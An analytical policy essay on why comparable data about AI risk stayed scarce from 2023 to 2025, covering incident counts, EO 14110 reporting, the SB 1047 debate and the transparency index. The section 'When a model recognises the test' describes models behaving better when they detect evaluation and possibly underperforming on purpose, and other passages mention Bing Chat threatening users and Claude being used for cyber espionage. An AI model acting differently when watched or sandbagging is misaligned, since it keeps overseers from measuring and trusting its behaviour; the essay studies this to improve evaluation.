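Mengesha and colleagues propose using incident counts only as a minimum, since the true number of harms can't be lower than the number on record. A harm enters a database only if someone detects and reports it, and the report is then found and judged to be within the database's scope. Sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking victim who can afford a lawyer is likely to be recorded. A credit-scoring model that gives lower scores to people in certain postcodes, in a country without English-language media, may be replaced years later without anyone having identified the problem.

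The self-harm case shows how far apart the floor and the estimate can be:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| The same, without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Estimated conversations with unwanted replies | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |

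The rows need not grow at the same rate, because the cleaned-up entries mostly concern deaths and injuries, while the estimate counts conversations. Even so, removing duplicates and general stories cut the 77 entries for 2025 to three and reduced the growth from almost tenfold to threefold.

Comparing two floors also can't establish whether harms increased. If at least two harms occurred in one year and at least 12 in the next, the true number could still have fallen from 1,000 to 500. The floor becomes informative only when the record is nearly complete, and Mengesha and colleagues accept that at present it seldom affects their results. When they tried their method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, the data did not support any classification.

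### Software vulnerabilities: a count with a second measure

Computer security has a similar counting problem but better records. Public catalogues list known software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. By mid-November 2026 they had recorded more than 100,000 for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Many of the flaws had probably been in the software for years before people with better tools went looking for them.

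It would be easy to conclude that the rise is harmless. But the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%:

2025: fewer than 50,000 × 1.4% = fewer than 700 exploited

2026: more than 100,000 × 1.4% = more than 1,400 exploited

The total number of flaws doubled while the share exploited stayed constant, so attackers exploited about twice as many. If the extra searching had turned up only flaws that attackers ignore, the number exploited would have stayed around 700 and the share would have dropped to about 0.7%. The cause of the increase is less clear. Attackers may be using AI to exploit more flaws, they may be learning where to look from published flaws, or defenders may have become better at noticing attacks. The number of victims may have changed by a very different factor, since one flaw can expose a single company or millions of computers.

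The second measure makes the vulnerability count far more useful because it separates the flaws somebody has used from those that were only found. The closest equivalent for AI incidents would be the share that caused serious harm, but the severity grades aren't reliable enough to calculate it.

### What companies publish about misuse

AI developers can see misuse that the press never reports, including failed attempts, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all published accounts of it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company linked to the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's model Claude against about 30 organisations, and Claude carried out most of the operation. Modelling cyber risk requires this kind of detail about how attackers divide work with an AI system, and incident counts don't include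 it.

These accounts can't be combined into a time series. In May 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported five such operations in three months, or 1.7 a month. That October, its *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) reported more than 20 "operations and deceptive networks" since the start of the year, or at least 2.2 a month. The second figure covers hacking as well as propaganda, so the two can't be compared. Even under one definition, the number would depend partly on how hard OpenAI looked. Companies also decide which cases to publish and when. A group that loses its account can move to a model with freely downloadable weights, which it can use without a developer monitoring it.

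Company disclosures can also distort the incident databases. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many individual harms the matching self-harm entries in the AI Incident Database represented. They estimated two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking.

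## 2023 to 2025: the first US duty to report and the dispute over acting without data

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required American developers to tell the federal government about their most powerful AI models. Until then, outsiders had estimated training computation from published papers, and companies were starting to leave out the details needed for these estimates. The order let officials demand those details, but the requirement lasted less than 15 months.

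### What companies had to tell the government

The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that were good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. These tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

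Nobody can test a model for such abilities before it exists, so the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), used computing power as a provisional criterion. The duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. GPT-3 had used about a three-hundredth of the higher figure. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them if they could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the model threshold in

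10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

or in about five weeks at a third of full speed, the rate OpenAI had assumed for AlexNet.

The government was to receive information on:

- training that was under way or planned, and how the company protected it against sophisticated threats
- who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters), and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company had done about those flaws
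- the location and total power of large computing clusters

The tests included ones on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself. The list covered inputs, capability and safeguards. It did not specifically include exposure or incidents, so even full compliance would not have shown how many people used a model or how many were harmed by it. NIST was supposed to write guidance on red-team tests. Until it did, companies would report on tests they had designed themselves, so two companies' results might not be comparable.

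Biden's legal authority came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president demand information from companies to study whether American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department argued that the armed forces would need these models in their equipment, so the government had to know who was building them, how reliable they were and what an enemy could do with them. Americans for Prosperity (2024), a free-market campaign group, called this an abuse of a Korean War-era power and wanted the department to withdraw its plans. Using an existing law let the administration act without a vote in Congress. But the next president could cancel the order alone, and the act made companies' answers confidential.

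### One survey and a proposal for regular reports

On 26 January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing or planning to develop such models. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that the government had compelled developers to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results".

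The bureau later confirmed that it had collected information through the survey. It does not appear to have published any of it, not even the number of companies that replied. The act forbids publication unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. The answers may also have contained fewer test results than the announcement implied. The bureau assessed that "all or virtually all models in use" fell below the threshold, so companies probably had more to report about plans and security than about finished models above it.

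In September 2024 the bureau proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would have collected data every quarter, rather than once as a single survey does. Companies would have notified the bureau by fixed dates in January, April, July and October of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any purchase of a large cluster, that they were carrying out or planned within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions on the subjects listed in the order, and companies would have had 30 days to answer. A company that stopped such work would have had to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters.

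The proposal also specified that a multiply-and-add step would count as two operations, as in OpenAI's calculation for AlexNet. Without such a rule, one company could report twice as many operations as another for an identical training run.

In principle, this would have met several requirements of a usable series, including regular dates, consistent questions and coverage of unreleased models. Its weak point was the computation threshold, because better training methods could have let developers build equally capable models without reaching it and so drop out of the data. Officials intended to update the threshold, but every update would have changed which models the series covered.

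The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about two and a half full-time jobs. The estimate came from the agency that wanted the rule, but even ten times as many hours would have been a small cost for companies that could afford such training runs.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The department appears never to have finalized the proposed rule. The government is known to have surveyed the developers once while the order was in force, a period in which training computation for frontier language models grew about sevenfold, based on Epoch AI's estimated growth rate.

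Trump's June 2026 order is voluntary for companies. According to Defense One (2026), it encourages them to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before release and bars federal agencies from requiring licences or prior approval.

### A veto for want of a trajectory

While the Commerce proposal was open for comment, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of very large models. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

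Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied in a statement published by the California State Senate that it was "patently absurd" to suggest the bill lacked an empirical basis. He added that he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while the bill could still be changed.

In September 2024, nobody outside the AI companies could have produced much of an analysis of AI's trajectory from the available estimates of training computation, saturated tests and incident counts. The federal government had asked developers about unreleased models, but the answers were confidential. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that the governor was working on such an analysis with the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others. The resulting expert report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), accepts modelling, simulations and historical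 comparisons as evidence alongside observed harm.

### The case for a high standard of evidence

Li was also one of 17 researchers who had published a joint statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), five days before the veto. They argue that "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence of the risks, and warn that significant legislation without a clear understanding of those risks may do more harm than good. They find no solid evidence for the computing thresholds in Biden's order and the European Union's AI Act.

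In the meantime, they want more research into risks of every kind, from scams to extreme ones, and think transparency requirements for advanced models would help. They suggest that a registry of capable models might be useful, and call for an early-warning system that combines laboratory tests with reports of real-world harm. They also propose a blueprint that pairs possible conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, with policy responses. People who disagree about whether a condition will ever arise could still agree on what to do if it does.

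Arvind Narayanan, who signed the statement, makes a more sceptical argument with his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor in their book *AI Snake Oil*. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, who disagree, quote the passage in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). Narayanan and Kapoor write that estimating the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence is "not meaningful" because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. This can be checked for rain, because there are thousands of past forecasts to compare with the weather, but not for an event that has never happened and might happen only once. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should avoid committing themselves on the basis of speculative estimates.

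This is a good objection to writing a law around somebody's figure of 10%, but a weaker reason to ignore a danger, because having no calibrated estimate is different from having a low one. An analyst can also measure precursors and near misses before the first disaster, as nuclear engineers do, even if they don't yield a reliable estimate of the total risk.

Casper and his co-authors quote Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as saying that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's "marginal risks", meaning the danger it adds relative to existing computer systems. If 2% of would-be attackers succeed using a search engine and 3% succeed with a chatbot, the marginal risk is one percentage point. A test that measured only the 3% would exaggerate the chatbot's contribution.

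Bommasani and colleagues recommend the same comparison to guide research, whereas Casado makes it a condition for new regulation. Requiring it creates two difficulties. Each estimate needs a control group as well as a test of the model, so the evidence costs more and arrives later. The baseline also has to stay fixed. If each model is compared only with the one before, five successive increases of one percentage point each look small, even though together they raise the success rate from 2% to 7%.

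### The evidence dilemma

All of these writers face the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society vulnerable.

An invented example shows why the two choices aren't the only ones. Suppose a danger, if real, would cause losses of 100. A binding rule costs 5 and prevents losses of 80, but it is wasted if the danger isn't real. Alternatively, a government can first impose a reporting duty that costs 0.1 and reveals whether the danger is real, and pass the binding rule only if it is. If p is the probability that the danger is real, and d is the share of the preventable loss that occurs while the government waits for the reports, the expected net benefits are

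binding rule now: 80p − 5

reports first: p × [80(1 − d) − 5] − 0.1

| Chance that the danger is real | Binding rule now | Reports first, d = 0 | Reports first, d = 50% | Reports first, d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 7.4 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| 1% | −4.2 | 0.65 | 0.25 | −0.07 |

People who put the danger at 10% and people who put it at 1% disagree about the binding rule, but both should want the reports if little of the preventable loss would occur during the wait. At 10%, the binding rule becomes the better choice once that share exceeds 55%. The example optimistically assumes that the reports settle the question. One confidential survey, mostly about models that companies had not yet built, would have settled very little.

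### The case that existing evidence is biased

Casper and colleagues object to the demand for strong evidence partly because the evidence comes from companies, which choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's new chatbot, Bing Chat, threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but did not publish a report on what had gone wrong, although other developers could have learned from one.

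Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. A tester can easily spot a model insulting an ethnic group, and a developer can train it to stop. But the model may still associate that group with worse jobs or character traits, which takes careful study to detect. Standard tests don't necessarily help. One review that Casper and colleagues cite found that many safety benchmarks mostly measured general capability.

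A record without accidents can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of warnings. The formula for events that have not yet occurred shows how little the nine flights proved:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/9) ≈ 0.28

At the usual 95% level, they were compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% per flight.

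Other biases come from the researchers. Most AI researchers come from a few countries and are more likely than most people to benefit from the technology. Their studies of fairness tend to concentrate on Western concerns about race and gender, while discrimination in India may be based on caste, religion or which of the 22 official languages someone speaks. An analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers found that they overwhelmingly emphasised performance over users' rights and ethical principles. Industry money is also widespread in the field. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading conference in 2023, and most academic computer scientists in one study had worked for big technology companies or received money from them.

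Casper and colleagues expect most of these biases to hide risk, which is plausible for laboratory research, but other evidence can overstate it. News-based incident counts can exaggerate the growth of harm when journalists become more interested in AI. A company may also advertise a frightening ability because it makes the product look powerful. Officials therefore can't treat the published record as a random sample of what AI systems do.

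### The comparison with tobacco

Industries facing regulation have often asked for more research first. Casper and colleagues show how alike such arguments sound by quoting three with the subjects blacked out and inviting readers to guess which is about AI. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped the company deny the dangers of smoking, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

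The comparison shows that people can make a demand that sounds reasonable in bad faith, but it doesn't show that the demand is wrong. By 1965, doctors had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the industry was denying it. But independent experts still disagree about what the evidence on the worst AI dangers means. Casper and colleagues themselves describe the supporters of evidence-based policy as diverse and warn against judging them by quotations taken out of context.

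They criticize the 2024 statement more harshly, because its original text did not disclose that five of its 17 signatories had ties to companies, including Meta and several start-ups. In October 2024 the group added a note that some signatories had unlisted affiliations, but it did not say what they were. The criticism of the disclosure is fair, but it does not affect the argument about evidence.

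The ozone layer may be a better precedent for measurement. Scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction prompted them to look for it. If governments had considered only observed damage, there would have been less reason to build the instruments that found it.

### Rules that produce evidence

The central proposal in *Pitfalls* rests on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they conclude that the less a government knows, the more it needs process rules.

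They list 15 objectives, which include requiring developers to register frontier models, assess the models' risks, document their own use of computing power, and report on incidents and on how people use their systems. By their count, as of February 2025 the United States had fully achieved one objective, creating a government AI institute. It had partial proposals for two others, model registration and reports of computing use, but Trump had just revoked the order behind them. The European Union had at least partly achieved 14.

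Unless required to, a company may never create written evidence of risk. Lawyers advise engineers not to write down safety worries, because an opponent could use the document in court. Ford lost such a case over a car design in 1981. If every developer must write a risk assessment, none can protect itself by keeping no record, and a court could compare one company's precautions with another's.

Bommasani and colleagues want more rigorous studies before anyone settles on a computing threshold. Casper and colleagues agree that computation is a poor proxy for risk, but point out that the harm done by a badly chosen threshold depends on the type of rule. A bad threshold can block a harmless product if it decides who may release a model, but only creates paperwork for a harmless company if it decides who has to register.

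They consider two objections to their programme. The first is that it would burden developers. They reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to do the most demanding parts, such as risk assessments. The Commerce Department's estimate of 5,000 hours supports them, although the department's proposal covered far fewer subjects than their 15. The second objection is that reports could lead to stricter regulation later. They answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy shouldn't be protected from knowing what it consumes.

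The Bureau of Industry and Security called the information it planned to collect "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it. A file describing how every leading developer guards its models would be valuable to a spy. Keeping the file secret reduces that danger, but then outside researchers can't check it, and a state governor who wants to see how AI capability and risk are changing can't use it. Casper and colleagues propose giving regulators the full documents and the public redacted ones, which is a sensible compromise only if the redacted versions keep the numbers.

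Delay is a more serious problem. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticises Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, for wanting transparency laws such as California's SB 53 first and stricter laws only after more evidence has been gathered. Amodei also expects "powerful AI" within one or two years, and governments rarely pass two rounds of laws that fast. This corresponds to the case in the invented example where most of the loss occurs during the wait. Anyone who accepts Amodei's timetable has good reason to prepare the stricter laws while the reports are still being collected.

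### Where the sides agree

The two groups of researchers disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. "Highly committal" policy and substantive regulation largely overlap, and neither group would require the highest standard of evidence for a duty to disclose. Casper and colleagues' main complaint about the 2024 statement is that its milestones were too vague to commit anyone to anything. For example, one milestone was a taxonomy of AI risks, but a detailed one already existed.

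By July 2025 all 17 signatories, joined by three others, had made more specific proposals. They now wanted governments to require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, especially to the public, and to protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. They cited the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries as examples of how calls for evidence can excuse inaction. This time they also listed their industry ties.

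They still disagree about how much weight to give predictions of harm that nobody has observed, and that affects when a government should move from requiring reports to imposing restrictions. Casado's condition is stricter than either group's because he would keep the existing rules until the marginal risk is understood. It is unclear whether he would make an exception for reporting.

Kapoor has also looked for agreement with people who expect much faster progress. In November 2025, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, by Kapoor and others, supported developer transparency, independent audits and greater government capacity to track AI.

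That April, Narayanan and Kapoor had set out their own view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They were sceptical of sudden superintelligence and expected the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations adopt it than on what the models can do. They wanted policy to focus on making society more resilient. If they are right, a government that tracks capability well could still badly misjudge when the effects will arrive, unless it also measures how organisations use AI and how well they cope when it fails.

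## Why comparable data stayed scarce from 2023 to 2025

In 2024, when Newsom asked for an analysis of AI's trajectory, well over a hundred million people were already using chatbots whose behavior the makers could observe. The makers may have kept their data private or published them in forms that nobody could compare. The measurements may also have been too difficult or expensive, or nobody may have been responsible for repeating them every year.

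These causes need different remedies. A law can make a company disclose how many users it has, but it can't produce a valid test of deception. Ziosi and colleagues similarly sort the open problems in AI risk management into three groups. In the first, scientists haven't agreed on a method. In the second, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and in the third, people agree on what to do but do it badly.

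### What companies stopped publishing

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, such as the size of their training data. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model.) According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the ten developers in the first edition, in October 2023, scored 37 on average. The average rose to 58 in May 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported a fall to 41.

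The index is a poor time series, for familiar reasons. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies published new information on 16.6 questions on average. For 2025 the researchers rewrote most of the questions, often making them stricter, and kept only nine unchanged. They also scored a different set of companies each time. Five large American developers appear in all three editions:

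| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of these five | 38.0 | 49.6 | 38.4 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

For these five, the fall is about 11 points rather than 17, and stricter questions may explain some of that. Facts that companies once disclosed and later withheld are better evidence of growing secrecy. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft's Azure as the provider of its computing power, and AI21 Labs, a smaller Israeli developer, reported training on 1.2 trillion tokens with 6 × 10²³ FLOP. In 2025 neither company gave this information for its newer model. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency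 Index* (2025). But IBM and the business-software company Writer became more transparent, and IBM's score of 95 was the highest in the index's history.

Companies were most secretive about what went into their models and what happened after release. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computation their final training runs used, and no company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. On average, companies met 69% of the criteria on acceptable-use policies but only 25% of those on usage data.

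Withheld data can also create a false trend. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) shows reported parameter counts staying near one trillion for three years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had stopped disclosing parameter counts for several of their largest models, so the plateau probably understates how much models grew.

Outsiders partly filled the gap. Epoch AI has identified 33 models that it estimates took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It has more trouble estimating the total computing power each developer controls. OpenAI disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, and Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI* converts that capacity to the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are much less certain because their parent companies own the hardware.

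### The reasons companies give

Google explained many of its refusals. It told Wan and colleagues that specific numbers on training computation "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" and could also help attackers reverse-engineer its models if combined with other details.

A language model's training computation is roughly six times its parameters multiplied by its training tokens, so anyone who knows two of these quantities can estimate the third. The computation alone doesn't determine the other two. A run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP could have trained a model with one trillion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, or one with half as many parameters on twice as many tokens. Google's reply is therefore a stronger argument against publishing everything than against publishing only the computation, and it is weaker still against confidential reports to a government.

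Google also feared that attackers who knew where its training data came from could plant harmful material there. Anthropic called the information proprietary on 27 of the 100 questions. Yet eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their models from theft, so they evidently think it is safe to disclose some security information.

Wan and colleagues suggest that fear of lawsuits was another motive. Copyright owners were suing several developers over training data, and Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion. A published risk assessment could also help an injured customer in court. This motive fits lawyers' advice to engineers not to write down safety worries, though nobody has measured how much the fear of lawsuits influenced what AI companies published.

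IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business. But IBM put the model's total cost at $10 million, and the company may have had fewer valuable secrets to protect than OpenAI or Google.

A company's customer base also seems to affect its score. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to demand information before buying. One company that declined to take part said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for firms that serve businesses, but the three highest scorers all serve businesses.

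### Published results that don't match

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) checked whether the developers of seven leading models had reported results on nine common capability tests and nine common tests of safety and responsible behaviour. Of the 63 possible results of each kind, developers had reported 36 for capability and five for safety.

The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both released in late 2025, show what this means for anyone trying to compare two models:

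| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Reported for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests, out of nine | 8 | 8 | At least 7 |
| Safety and responsibility tests, out of nine | 1 | 3 | 0 |

OpenAI's one safety result came from StrongREJECT, which measures how well a model resists attempts to get around its refusals. Anthropic reported three others.

Secrecy doesn't explain this mismatch. Wan and colleagues, who assessed slightly older models, gave OpenAI and Anthropic the same mark on 85 of 100 questions. Both companies had published risk tests at release and evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Stanford HAI notes that developers do a good deal of internal safety testing but rarely report it on a common set of tests. Developers have a commercial reason to report capability results this way, since a good score on a well-known test helps to sell a model, whereas a bad safety score could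 frighten customers and create legal risk.

Even a shared test can produce scores that aren't comparable. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. With ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Two companies could honestly report scores of 20% and 89% for the same model. Scores also rise if the test questions were in the training data. A model that would otherwise answer 60% of questions correctly will score about 64% if it has memorised the answers to a tenth of them. None of the 13 companies disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for risk tests. Stanford HAI notes that independent testing does not always confirm what developers report, which is why these details matter.

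Companies also choose their own danger thresholds. Of the 13 companies, seven disclosed levels at which they would consider a risk unacceptable or add safeguards. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the organisation's research into company policies that allow weaker safeguards when a competitor releases a similar model. Such a policy could require different safeguards for the same test result in successive years.

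GovAI researchers helped propose STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, which would make it easier to tell whether two companies had run similar tests. The law did little to make results comparable. Jackson and colleagues point out that the European Union's code of practice requires "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define the term, and that experts don't agree on what it means.

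### What is hard to measure

Some blanks in Stanford HAI's comparison are easier to justify, because tests of the same trait can measure different things. Hallucination, a model's tendency to present false information as fact, is one example. One public test measures how often models add false information when summarising a document. Another consists of 6,000 knowledge questions, which models may decline to answer. Two versions of the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3.2 model had a hallucination rate of 5.3% on the first test and 82% on the second. Both figures may be correct, but neither shows how often the model misleads people in ordinary use.

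The leading models on the summarising test had rates between 1.3% and 2.9% in one year and between 1.8% and 5.4% in the next. The second list contained different models, so the increase doesn't show that any model became worse.

Small changes in wording can alter the results too. KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions, tests whether models can distinguish what someone believes from what is true. OpenAI's GPT-4o was 98.2% accurate on true beliefs, but only 64.4% accurate when users stated a false belief as their own. If one question in ten is of the second kind and the rest are of the first, its overall accuracy is

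0.9 × 98.2% + 0.1 × 64.4% ≈ 94.8%

If four in ten situations are of the second kind, the average drops to 84.7%. A propensity is always an average over situations like these, so someone has to decide which ones to include and how much weight to give each. The natural weights come from ordinary conversations, which the companies keep secret, and this makes the weighting even harder.

Fairness is especially hard to standardise because a measure that suits a hiring tool may be wrong for medical diagnosis. Stanford HAI considers refusals and resistance to attack more uniformly measurable, so difficulty is a weak reason for omitting them. Those results still depend on how hard the tester tries to make the model fail. On the safety benchmark AILuminate, several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings under ordinary use, but every model tested did worse under deliberate attack.

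### Experts and volunteers cost money

A test of long tasks needs a human comparison to show how demanding the tasks are. If a test has 100 tasks that each take a skilled person eight hours, and three people attempt every task at $100 an hour, their work costs $240,000. Once models can handle 40-hour tasks, a test of the same design costs $1.2 million. Later attempts to build a series of comparable measurements also ran short of hard tasks and lost access to retired models.

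Dangerous abilities are even more expensive to measure properly, because what matters is how much a model helps a person. Luca Righetti of GovAI estimated that if AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make pathogens as complex as influenza and helped them plan attacks, the annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1%. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar central estimates, but all were highly uncertain.

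A trial could measure the first step of that calculation with a harmless substitute task. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model, and the constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. If the model raises success from 5% to 15%, n is about 137 per group, so the trial needs about 270 people in a laboratory. Measuring a trend would require another trial for each new generation of models, and a model could be out of date before its trial ended. The developers could afford repeated trials, but few university groups could.

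### When a model recognises the test

A model may recognise a test because the prompt is unusually tidy or offers an implausibly convenient opportunity to misbehave. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported models that wrote in their reasoning that a situation looked like a test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its rate of bad behaviour will be lower in tests than in ordinary use.

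Suppose a model misbehaves in a share h of ordinary situations, recognises a share a of test situations, and always behaves well when it does. Then

measured rate = h × (1 − a)

Suppose one model recognises 20% of tests and its successor recognises 80%. If both misbehave in 1% of ordinary situations but never in tests they recognise, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 0.8% to 0.2%. The new model looks four times safer, although its behaviour in ordinary use hasn't changed. The trend would be unaffected if the recognition rate stayed constant, but recognition may well improve as models become more capable, and the bias would then grow over time.

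The error can also go the other way, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction may do things it would not do otherwise. A model might also deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, so its score would understate what it can do. Counting a model's remarks about being tested gives only a rough minimum for *a*, since a model can recognise a test without saying so. Testers could replay real conversations instead, but they would need the companies' records and a way to protect users' privacy.

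### Nobody had the job of keeping a series

Most of the regular measurements came from universities and nonprofits that could change or drop them at will. The AI Index, which publishes much of the evidence on missing safety results, ends its summary of the subject with an appeal for donations. The 2025 transparency index took its team a year. Two people independently scored 13 companies on 100 questions each, which made 2,600 judgements. When a statistical office changes its questions, it normally uses the old and new versions side by side for a while so that it can link the results. Doing so would have nearly doubled this team's scoring.

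Automation may reduce the effort that some of this work takes. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for public information about six companies that had not submitted reports. For each company, on average, the agent found information their team had missed on 13 questions and missed information the team had found on eight. Experts still had to check the agent's findings, and an agent cannot find information that a company has never published.

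Governments did not provide much continuity either. The American reporting duty led to one known survey before its repeal. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias. Four months later the United States renamed its own safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its priorities. A data series has to continue through changes like these, even if they were sensible. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, also says that government bodies are usually short of expertise and staff.

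The self-driving car company Waymo reports its autonomous mileage to California every year because the state requires it. Google, which has the same parent company, had no such duty to publish how much people used its chatbot. A mile is easier to define than a risky conversation, but the comparison suggests that companies' secrecy about usage depends largely on what the law allows.

### Which explanation fits which quantity

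The four explanations overlap, and no study has separated their effects. The evidence supports a rough assignment:

| Quantity | Main obstacle | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Secrecy | Developers know the figures, and outsiders can estimate only some of them |
| Capability | Lack of comparability, then cost | Companies publish scores readily, but settings differ and tests wear out |
| Propensity | Difficulty | Testers haven't agreed on which situations to use, and models may recognise them |
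| Safeguards | Lack of comparability, then difficulty | Companies report different tests, and results depend on the attacker's skill |
| Exposure | Secrecy | Developers record use in order to run and bill for their services |
| Incidents or harm | No responsible body, then difficulty | Evidence is scattered, and victims may not know that AI was involved |

The argument that data stayed scarce because companies kept them secret is strongest for data on exposure. OpenAI has released user totals when it chose to, and Anthropic's published analysis of a million consumer conversations shows that companies can release detailed statistics without identifying individual users. Secrecy is only part of the explanation, though. IBM and Writer say that they lack information about how their business customers use their models, and someone who downloads a model can run it without the developer knowing.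 Still, if the large chatbot companies had opened their records in 2024, researchers could have begun a useful data series within weeks.

Opening the records would have helped less with measuring models' propensity for harmful behavior. To estimate from its self-harm tests how often its models gave unwanted replies in ordinary use, OpenAI would have needed a representative sample of conversations, a consistent definition of an unwanted reply, and judges who could apply that definition reliably. Other harmful tendencies, such as subtle manipulation, are harder to define.

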